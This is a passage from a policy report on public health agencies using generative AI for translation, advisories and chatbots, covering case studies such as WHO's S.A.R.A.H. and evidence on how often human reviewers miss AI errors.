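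An ordinary read-through helps least with translations, because the official who approves the advisory often cannot read the translated version. The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from hospitals. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, checked 647 sentences. Google Translate translated 92% of them accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones had errors that could have caused significant harm. At the Chinese rate, a 20-sentence advisory would contain one or two such errors on average.

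Current language models surely translate better than the older kind of software Google Translate used in 2019, but the gap between the two languages still matters. Models are trained on far more text in Spanish than in Somali or Haitian Creole, so an agency can't take a good result in one language as evidence about another.

The reader who checks the translation should compare it with the English sentence by sentence, because a fluent translation can contain errors that are noticeable only next to the original. Negatives, numbers, times and local terms need the closest attention. "Cooling centre", for instance, could be translated as a phrase for a refrigeration company. Having a model translate the text back into English instead takes little effort and finds some mistakes, but the model may turn an odd phrase back into the intended English and so hide the error.

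A small department may have nobody who reads Somali, and a Somali heatwave warning is no use if it arrives after the heatwave. The department can prepare in spring by paying a translator for 30 standard sentences with gaps for dates and places. Staff can then fill the gaps during the heatwave without using the model. For an unexpected message, such as one about a chemical leak, an unchecked translation of "stay indoors and close the windows" may still be better than none, provided that someone checks it as soon as possible.

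### Telling the public about AI

The European Union's AI Act makes review part of its disclosure rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that the text is AI-generated or manipulated. A heat advisory is such a text.

Text is exempt from disclosure if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. An agency that follows the steps above for its heat advisory is therefore exempt, but one that lets a model post air quality warnings without anyone reading them must disclose, even if it takes responsibility for everything on its website.

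Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be. An official who only glances at a page could claim the exception, at least until regulators or courts decide otherwise. An agency that wants to rely on the exception would be wise to record who checked the text and what they checked it against.

The CDC advises other agencies to disclose AI use in public-facing products even when a person has reviewed them, which in that respect goes further than the EU rule. But the CDC's own website notice is general, so a reader of one fact sheet can't tell whether AI helped to write it. The guide that McGill describes includes sample disclaimers for websites. A useful disclaimer would also include who checked the text and whom to contact about a mistake. A warning such as "AI may make errors" leaves the checking to readers, who are usually the least able to do it.

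A live chatbot's answer can't qualify for the exception, because nobody reviews it. A private answer may not count as published text, but Article 50 also has a separate duty that applies. If a system talks directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Knowing that an answer comes from AI does not help someone judge whether it is right.

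### S.A.R.A.H., the World Health Organization's chatbot

The best-studied public health chatbot is S.A.R.A.H., or "Sarah", which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced on 2 April 2024. It appeared as an animated woman and talked with users in eight languages about subjects such as smoking, stress and diet. WHO calls it a research prototype (*S.A.R.A.H*).

The chatbot had some sensible safeguards. Its developers programmed it to keep to WHO's subjects and not to discuss specific drugs, according to *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024). It still said that the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was in clinical trials, more than a year after US regulators had approved it. When asked whether hepatitis deaths were rising, it gave figures from a recent WHO report only after the user told it to check WHO's website. It also could not tell a radiologist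 where to get a mammogram in Washington.

Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, measured Sarah's answers more systematically. They put 12 popular Google searches on how to quit smoking to Sarah, BeFreeGPT (their own quit-smoking chatbot) and a generic version of ChatGPT. Two people scored each answer on nine items. Sarah met 72.2% of them, BeFreeGPT 50% and the generic chatbot 47.8%.

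WHO's official chatbot, Sarah, did much better than the other two on manner but only slightly better on the advice itself. Three of the nine items concern manner (clear language, empathy and keeping the conversation going), and Sarah scored between 92% and 100% on these. The other six cover the advice, such as whether the answer recommends counselling or nicotine replacement and avoids misinformation. The averages for those six were about 60% for Sarah, 56% for the generic chatbot and 47% for BeFreeGPT.

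Most of the failures were omissions. Sarah mentioned ways to handle cravings in half of its answers, and its score for prescription drugs was only 17%. Sarah gave misinformation in one of its 12 answers, compared with three for the generic chatbot and four for BeFreeGPT. All three chatbots recommended gummies as a way to quit. Abroms and colleagues scored only the first 150 words of one answer to each question, so longer conversations might have filled some of the gaps.

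Two other groups were harsher. Harrison and colleagues describe a study in which researchers presented S.A.R.A.H. with ten false health claims. Some of its replies changed the subject or offered no evidence against the claim, and the researchers called the chatbot a potential threat to trust in WHO. van Kolfschooten, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits*, tried the chatbot and showed it to 25 young people in Rotterdam. When a user mentioned suicidal thoughts, it advised them to seek clinical help but gave no telephone number or other concrete resource. The chatbot had no age check. Users could fill in a general survey but had no clear way to report a harmful answer, and the researchers found no evidence of active monitoring.

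WHO warned users that the chatbot's answers might not be accurate. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues consider this disclaimer legally sound but awkward for an organisation whose name leads people to expect reliable answers. The chatbot is no longer in public use. WHO describes it as a proof of concept that helped researchers work out which safeguards a wider launch would need. That is a reasonable use of a prototype, but more than 40,000 people had used this one by the time Abroms and colleagues wrote.

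### Chatbots with narrower jobs

Harrison and colleagues found three other chatbots in public health practice, all with more limited tasks.

Maya is a chatbot on the website of the Texas branch of WIC, a US food programme for women, infants and children. It helps people find offices and approved shops, report a lost card and upload documents. In interviews, 19 mothers described it as more efficient than visiting a clinic, calling a hotline or sending an email. Interviews can't measure how often its answers were right, but someone given a wrong answer about an office usually makes a wasted trip and soon discovers the mistake. Maya was still running in January 2026.

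The chatbot Chloe, which has since closed, answered questions about COVID-19 in Canada, in English and French, using information from vetted websites. A separate model detected questions that those sources could not answer. Chloe's overall accuracy was 81.8% in English and 71.3% in French. For handling unanswerable questions, the figures were 90.5% and 70.6%. This safety feature was much weaker in French, and an agency that tested only the English version would have missed this.

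CareCall, a chatbot in South Korea, phones socially isolated people and chats with them much as a social worker would. It alerts public agency workers when something in a call seems worrying, so that they can follow up. The 21 workers whom researchers interviewed were mostly positive, because the calls reached more people and revealed needs the workers might have missed. But the calls also created more work. When people did not answer, perhaps because they disliked talking to a machine, staff had to phone them to check that they were safe.

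Maya and Chloe are not generative chatbots in the way S.A.R.A.H. was, so the comparison shows more about scope than about current technology.

### The dietary guidance site that sent users to Grok

In early 2026 the US government took nearly the opposite approach. Its website for the new federal dietary guidelines, RealFood.gov, invited visitors to type a question about food into a box. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* reported that the box simply redirected them to Grok, the general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and that Grok also answered dangerous questions unrelated to nutrition.

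*RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees* (Mullin, 2026) found that some of Grok's ordinary answers contradicted the government's own guidelines. Grok was not necessarily wrong on those points, since nutrition experts also disagree with parts of the guidelines. But a parent who read the page and then used the chat box could get two different answers from what looked like one official source. In STAT News' *We tested the government's official new AI nutrition tool*, the site's own chatbot gave a mixed assessment of the new food pyramid, although a Food and Drug Administration official had promised "clear and concise answers at the click of a button".

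A White House official told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that this was the publicly available version of Grok and that people could use any AI model they liked, according to Government Executive (2026). The White House and the two departments involved did not answer questions about guardrails. The site later changed its wording from "Use Grok" to "use AI", according to Futurism's *Veggie Tales*. FedScoop noticed that HHS had left this use of Grok out of its AI inventory.

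The government came close to vouching for Grok when it linked to it as a source of "real answers" on a page about its own advice. That goes further than pointing people to a tool that millions already use, as a library might point visitors to a search engine without vouching for every result. Journalists tested Grok with questions they chose themselves, so nobody has measured how often its answers were wrong.

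The government has since launched its own chatbot, America.gov, which the administration wants to become the main portal for federal services, according to *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026). The physician Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects, and reports both right and wrong answers in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026).

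### How well models know official guidance

The UK Health Security Agency built a test for this called PubHealthBench, described in *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025). The team collected UK government guidance documents, split them into sections and used a model to pick out those that contained a recommendation. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote two multiple-choice questions about each of these sections, each with one right answer and six wrong ones. After filtering, 8,090 questions from 687 documents remained. Experts reviewed 800 of them and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, mostly because a second answer was equally good. A perfect model would therefore score about 97%.

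The researchers then asked 760 of the reviewed questions again without the answer options, as a member of the public would. A second model compared each free-form answer with the guidance and marked it as consistent or not. None of the models could search the web.

| | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| Phi-4-14B | 87% | 39% |
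| Gemma-3-12B | 80% | 52% |
| People with a search engine | 88% | not tested |

The people in the last row were not public health specialists, and the researchers encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on each question.

Multiple choice is easier because the right answer is among the options, and a model can often find it by ruling out the others. In free-form answers, the main faults were leaving out parts of the guidance or contradicting it. The best model on these answers, o1, seemed to have particular trouble with timing, such as when to do something after an exposure. Some models' scores also fell much more than others' between multiple choice and free-form answers. GPT-4.5 came first on multiple choice but tied for fifth in free-form answers, so an agency that chose a chatbot by its multiple-choice score could choose badly. More encouragingly, the models did best on guidance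 written for the general public, where o1 reached 86%.

All of these models are now old, and the multiple-choice version of PubHealthBench has become easy. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a large set of medical tests. Of the 19 tests with checkable answers, PubHealthBench had the highest average score, at 83%, even though many of the models were small. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also reports large gains. It says GPT-5.5 Instant, which it released to free users in May 2026, performs about as well on health conversations as its strongest models at the time. Those conversations cover health in general and do not test whether an answer matches one country's official advice.

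The most useful newer result comes from the same UK team. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with access to the guidance through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Ten of the 11 scored between 96% and 99.5% on multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on modest equipment, rose from 80% to 98%.

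Free-form answers improved less evenly. The medium and large models included the key points in roughly 88% to 97% of answers, but even the best model kept strictly to the relevant passage in only 64%. Its other answers added advice, often from other passages that the search had returned. This 64% is not comparable with o1's 74% because the scoring was stricter, counting an added sentence as a fault even if another official document supports it.

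Extra advice can make an answer wrong even when every word is official. For example, a parent might ask how to keep a baby cool and get an answer that includes a line from the guidance for care homes, which is wrong for the baby. The tests also leave out questions that the guidance doesn't answer, so the scores do not show whether a model would tell the user that it has no answer.

### What can replace review before use

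Chatbots have some advantages over leaflets. They are available at night, they can answer a person's specific question, and they may make a given mistake only now and then, whereas an error in a leaflet reaches everyone who reads it. But outsiders can see a leaflet and report its mistakes. Usually only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer, and they may not notice a mistake because they didn't know the answer. An agency that doesn't review a chatbot's answers before people see them therefore needs several other safeguards, because none is enough alone.

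If the county with the heatwave also wants a chatbot, its first decision is which topics the chatbot may discuss. Cooling centres, opening hours and general advice on keeping cool would be a reasonable scope. "My mother takes water tablets, should she drink more?" is outside it, because the answer depends on the mother's illness. Chatbots can keep to such limits well. Abroms and colleagues tried five known tricks for derailing chatbots on three chatbots, and none worked. But too narrow a scope makes a chatbot useless, as the question about mammograms showed.

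Approved sources also help, as the UK results show, but they don't fully determine what the model writes. Abroms and colleagues gave BeFreeGPT the official US guideline on quitting smoking and told the chatbot to follow it, but it recommended replacing cigarettes with vapes, contrary to the guideline. For the few questions where a mistake could kill someone, such as the signs of heatstroke, a chatbot should display fixed text that staff have approved in advance. Someone must also be responsible for keeping the sources current, so that if a cooling centre closes, they are updated that day.

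Tests before launch should include bad questions as well as good ones. The three quit-smoking chatbots did fairly well on medication, but all except S.A.R.A.H. did badly on hypnosis and necklaces, which people also search for. Staff could write 100 questions, including some that the guidance does not answer, and ask each one five times in every language, since a chatbot's answer may change from one day to the next. At one minute per answer, reading the 500 answers in one language takes a little over eight hours. The county would have to repeat at least part of this whenever the model changed. S.A.R.A.H.'s users could not have known of such a change because, as van Kolfschooten and colleagues note, nobody told them which model they were talking to.

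A chatbot can refer people only if someone is available to take the call. If it holds 2,000 conversations a day and 2% of them need a nurse, nurses will have to take 40 calls a day in the week when they are busiest. A county that cannot staff these calls should give the emergency number and a helpline known to be open, and narrow the chatbot's scope.

Once the chatbot is running, staff can read a random sample of its conversations. Suppose 2% of its answers are seriously wrong and staff read 50 conversations a day, each with one answer. They have a 36% chance of seeing no wrong answers on the first day and about a 5% chance of seeing none in three days. If the chatbot has had 6,000 conversations by then, about 120 people have received a wrong answer. Sampling therefore limits how long a fault lasts but doesn't protect the first people it affects. Staff can find some faults sooner by also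 reading every conversation that mentions a baby, a medicine or chest pain.

A model could judge all 2,000 conversations, but its verdicts may be unreliable. Feldman and colleagues compared a model's verdicts on 100 answers with those of two experts. The model agreed with the experts hardly more often than chance on whether the answers were factually consistent with the guidance. The experts did not agree with each other very well either. A stronger model might do better, but the county would have to test it before relying on it.

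Reading conversations also conflicts with privacy. WHO made visits to S.A.R.A.H. anonymous and let users choose whether to share their questions, according to Nix. That protected people who asked about embarrassing subjects, but it made mistakes harder to find and left no obvious way to contact anyone who had received a wrong answer. The county could remove names, delete the conversations after a month and tell users at the start that staff may read them. RealFood.gov had a more basic problem, because the conversations took place on an outside company's service.

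The county should decide in advance when to switch the chatbot off. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed, 2026) lists four capabilities a health agency needs, one of which includes oversight throughout a system's life and decommissioning. A workable rule names the events that trigger a shutdown, such as one confirmed answer that could have caused serious harm, or a change in the guidance that staff have not yet added to the sources. It also names an employee on each shift who can shut the chatbot down without calling a meeting. After a shutdown, visitors would see the reviewed heat advisory and a telephone number in place of the chat box.

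## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Nearly all the safeguards agencies place between a draft and its readers depend on someone noticing a mistake in text that reads well. Researchers can test how often people do this by planting errors in AI output and counting how many remain after review. They have mostly tested doctors and paid online workers rather than public health agency staff.

### Doctors editing AI-drafted messages

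More than 100 US health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested in a simulation how well doctors check such drafts. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the replies contained an error:

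- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot
- a reply that took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts containing four errors and on average missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 of the 20 (65%) missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so about 20% or more must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An agency therefore can't take edits as proof that anyone checked the facts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

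Twenty doctors is a small sample, so if 13 of them miss an error, the true miss rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%. The doctors may also have been less careful because they knew no real patient was waiting. People overlooked misspelt drug names long before language models existed, and nobody in the experiment checked drafts written by a colleague, so it doesn't show how many of the misses were due to AI.

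A health department's own staff may miss more or fewer than two thirds of the errors. The vaccination error is the closest to a department's work, and a department's reviewer can check for it with the current guidance open beside the draft. The reviewer also usually has longer for an advisory than a doctor has for one message in a full inbox. But the doctors had clinical training, which a communications officer may lack, and most of them still missed the sick child. The experiment is good evidence that an expert's read-through can fail badly, but much weaker evidence of how well a line-by-line comparison with a source would work.

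### Trials of automation bias

Researchers need a comparison group to show that AI output itself causes people's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* in NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

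The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the doctors did equally well on the three unaltered cases, they scored about 28 points lower on the flawed ones. Without an untrained group, the trial couldn't show whether the training helped, but the training clearly didn't solve the problem.

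Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

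Citations can lead reviewers to accept a model's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources. This raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, though, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

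The numbers are small, and doctors who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support in a citation. Still, the result matters for checking evidence summaries, because opening a source only helps if the reviewer reads it critically enough to notice when it doesn't support the sentence.

The way a tool presents its answer also affects how often reviewers catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. Neither a diagnosis alone nor a list of five possible diagnoses had a statistically significant effect. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63%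 to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering other possibilities. An inspector given a list of suggested violations could easily do the same.

However, explanations are not a reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made doctors agree more with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. It also describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. This suggests that agencies could have staff commit to a view before seeing the AI's without losing all the benefit. But the doctors in the dermatology study had also committed to an answer first, and they gave up a correct one in 17 of 48 cases.

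Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a more successful remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true gain could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. Because they saw the test accuracy and the case ratings together, it is unclear which helped. The rating models may also spot planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

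### Which errors people notice

Many agency reviewers do work that is closer to checking a figure in a table than to diagnosing a patient. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of checking with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly from an AI, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct.

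The reviewers caught 82% of the errors in which the figure itself was garbled, for example by two confused digits. They caught 77% of those in which the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions to spot, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. A surveillance reviewer checking whether a case meets an official definition is looking for this third kind of error.

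Beck and colleagues also offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of the workers. It made no difference, though at £0.75 it was small. Workers who were sceptical of AI made fewer mistakes than those who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through. An agency could therefore avoid giving the checking to the colleague who is keenest on the tool.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

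Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, doubts that a rule requiring human oversight protects anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examines 41 such policies. The argument has three premises:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. People mostly can't do this. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor the power to override the algorithm reliably changes that.
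3. A required reviewer nevertheless makes the system look safe. Officials adopt tools that they would otherwise question, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that sold it.

If all three are true, a rule that requires human review can legitimise a flawed system without correcting it. Working conditions make this more likely. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An analyst who must approve thousands of suggested redactions is in that position.

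The trials above support the second premise for some tasks. But how well people catch errors depends on what they have to check and what they can check it against. Green wrote before ChatGPT, and largely about algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A reviewer checking whether a trial enrolled 200 patients can look up the answer, which a judge can't do for a prediction.

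The best evidence for this reply comes from Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. During six real systematic reviews covering 63 studies, they compared data extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by versions of the model Claude and verified by a person. The AI-assisted method was right for 91.0% of the items, compared with 89.0% for the human-only method. Major errors were about equally common (2.5% with AI and 2.7% without), and the AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

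These figures show that the whole process was at least as accurate as the one it would replace, which is what an agency needs to know before adopting it. But they can't be used to work out how many of Claude's errors the reviewers caught, because some of the accuracy came from the model itself.

Green accepts that oversight might work. Before adopting an algorithm, Green proposes, an agency should have to justify using one at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and submit both to public review. The two sides therefore agree that agencies should test their reviewers, but they disagree about how much to rely on untested ones. Green would not count an untested reviewer as a safeguard, which seems right for a dosing advisory but is stricter than necessary for a meeting summary.

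The third premise is harder to answer, because even competent reviewers can take the blame for a bad purchase. A signed log, like the one in Ashland County, records who approved a text. It would be fairer if it also recorded how much time the reviewer had and which sources were available.

### How many errors remain

Suppose an agency produces 1,000 drafts a year and 50 contain a serious error. If reviewers miss two thirds of these errors, as the doctors in Biro's study did, about 33 drafts will still contain one. The agency sees only the 17 corrections, so it may well conclude that its review works.

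A second reader with the same miss rate, working independently, would leave two thirds of the 33, or about 22. In general, with *E* errors, a miss rate of *m* and *k* independent readers,

remaining errors = *E* × *m*ᵏ.

Readers are rarely independent, though. They tend to trust the same polished sentences, and none of them can find an invented figure without opening the source. If readers can't detect 25 of the 50 errors from the draft alone, and each reader misses a third of the other 25, one reader still misses two thirds of all the errors, but adding more readers helps much less.

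| Readers | Errors left if readers are independent | Errors left if half are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 28 |
| 3 | 15 | 26 |
| 10 | 1 | 25 |

Checking drafts more thoroughly catches more errors than adding reviewers. One reviewer who compares each draft with its source and misses only 10% of the errors would leave five out of 50. If each reviewer missed two thirds of the errors, the agency would need six independent reviewers to do as well.

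Agreement between readers can also be misleading. Two independent readers who each find 17 of the 50 errors will have only five or six in common. Statisticians estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of errors both readers found, which here correctly gives about 50. In the example with 25 invisible errors, each reader again finds 17, but they have about 11 in common, and the same calculation gives roughly 25. The review looks better because the readers agree more, but the estimate leaves out the 25 errors neither could see. Beck and colleagues likewise warn that agreement may overstate quality when several people have seen the same AI suggestions.

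Software can also share blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had frontier models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how much work it would take to check everything the systems flagged.

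### Why rarer errors are harder to notice

Only 4 of the 18 drafts in Biro's experiment had an error, and the researchers suggest that this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", meaning that people pay less attention when they rarely find anything. Serious errors can be much rarer in everyday work. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.47% of sentences contained an invention, and 44% of those inventions could have affected the patient's care. At that rate, a reviewer reads about 155 sentences for each invention that could affect care, which makes it hard to stay alert.

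Beck and colleagues varied whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong, and found that this made no difference to how carefully people checked the next seven. But ten tables are too few to show how carefully people would check after six months of good drafts.

Better models may also leave a mix of errors that is harder to catch. If half of the errors are garbled figures and half are misapplied definitions, reviewers with the catch rates in Beck's experiment would find about 57% of them. If a new model no longer garbles figures, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, would find 31% of the remaining errors.

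A better model is no more dangerous for a given task, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose serious errors fall from 50 to 5 per 1,000 drafts, while the reviewers' miss rate rises from two thirds to 90%. About 33 errors would get through with the old model, and four or five with the new one. But the review would catch far fewer errors for the time it takes. Reading 1,000 drafts at three minutes each takes 50 hours, so the agency would spend about three hours per error caught with the old model and 100 with the new one. The danger comes if the agency uses the same review to justify letting AI write ten times as many texts, or more serious ones.

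### Comparing the remedies

The costs below are rough and assume 1,000 drafts a year, with ten minutes to check each one against its source.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against sources | Good for extracting data (Gartlehner and colleagues) | 170 hours | Reader may see support where there is none |
| Separate second reader | Sound arithmetic, but only if the readers are independent | Another 170 hours | Shared blind spots |
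| Planted test errors | Measures how many errors reviewers miss; unproven as a way to improve them | 10 hours for 20 errors | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Random sample after review | Measures what got through | About 8 hours for 50 drafts | Leaves the other 950 uncorrected |
| Limits on workload | Indirect | Few hours, but some delay | Time alone doesn't supply the source |
| Authority to reject | Indirect | Almost nothing, apart from delay | No use if the reviewer misses the error |

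For serious texts, checking the draft against its source should come first, because it reveals errors that rereading the draft would not. This check works best when the reviewer has a specific question about each claim. Missed items were the most common mistake in both of Gartlehner's groups, so the reviewer also has to read the source for anything the draft left out.

A second reader should start from the source and not see the first reader's corrections. If both readers only read the draft, the agency pays twice for much the same check. A model can do part of the second reader's work faster than a person. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model took 3.5 hours to extract data from 11 papers, and people took 25 to 30 hours. Litvak's results suggest that a person should still check for omissions.

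The most direct way for a department to learn how often its reviewers miss errors is to plant some. Over a year, a coordinator could add 20 faulty drafts to the review queue, each with an old guideline, a wrong number or a missing warning. If reviewers catch 14, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which is imprecise but far better than having no estimate. Staff should know about the tests, and the coordinator needs a reliable way to stop the faulty drafts before they reach the public.

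A hospital pilot shows how sampling can work for routine text. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 31 doctors used AI to help write 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, the notes mentioned earlier, with a short survey. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. If the 356 were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes had an error that could have caused serious harm.

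As with surveillance records, a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If five of 1,000 reviewed drafts still have a serious error, a sample of 50 has a nearly four in five chance of missing all five.

**Workload.** In Beck's experiment, workers who took longer were somewhat more accurate after the researchers adjusted for other differences, but they also changed more figures that were already right. This is weak evidence for a limit on workload, but simple arithmetic supports one. A reviewer with four hours a day for checking can do 24 ten-minute checks. If 40 drafts arrive, 16 must wait or go to someone else. Otherwise, each check shrinks to six minutes without anyone having decided what to leave out.

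Reviewers should be able to reject a draft with little extra work. Workers marked fewer figures as wrong when Beck and colleagues asked them to supply the right figure for each error they marked. The effect was small, and accuracy didn't suffer, because the workers also made fewer mistaken corrections. Still, a reviewer is more likely to reject a draft if that takes a one-line reason rather than a rewrite. The reviewer's decision also has to stand when the head of the department wants the text out quickly.

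### When checking takes as long as writing

AI saves time only if

prompting + extra checking + (share of drafts discarded × time by hand) < time by hand.

Only checking beyond the usual review counts against the time AI saves, since a colleague would also review a serious text that a person had written. Suppose an advisory takes an hour to write by hand. With AI, the prompt takes 5 minutes and the extra checking takes 30. Staff also discard one draft in ten and write the advisory by hand, which adds 6 minutes on average. The total is 41 minutes, so AI saves 19. If the extra checking took 49 minutes, AI would save no time.

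Doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. Unwanted drafts add to the work. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote one for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. If staff spend half a minute reading each of 100 drafts and save two minutes on each of the 20 they use, they lose 10 minutes overall.

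Checking is quicker than doing the work when each item has a known place in a document. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot in which two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trials. They took 83 seconds per task when they had the model's answers to check and 114 seconds when they didn't, and their accuracy was 0.85 with the answers and 0.80 without. The answers helped them find the right passage even when the answers needed correcting.

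A reviewer has no source passage to check a judgement about whether the evidence supports a new recommendation against, so checking it properly means redoing the work while resisting a persuasive answer. A department would do better to have its expert write that part and use AI for the rest. In a clinic notice, for example, a pharmacist could write the two sentences on dosage and a model could draft the directions and opening hours, which anyone at the clinic can check in a minute.
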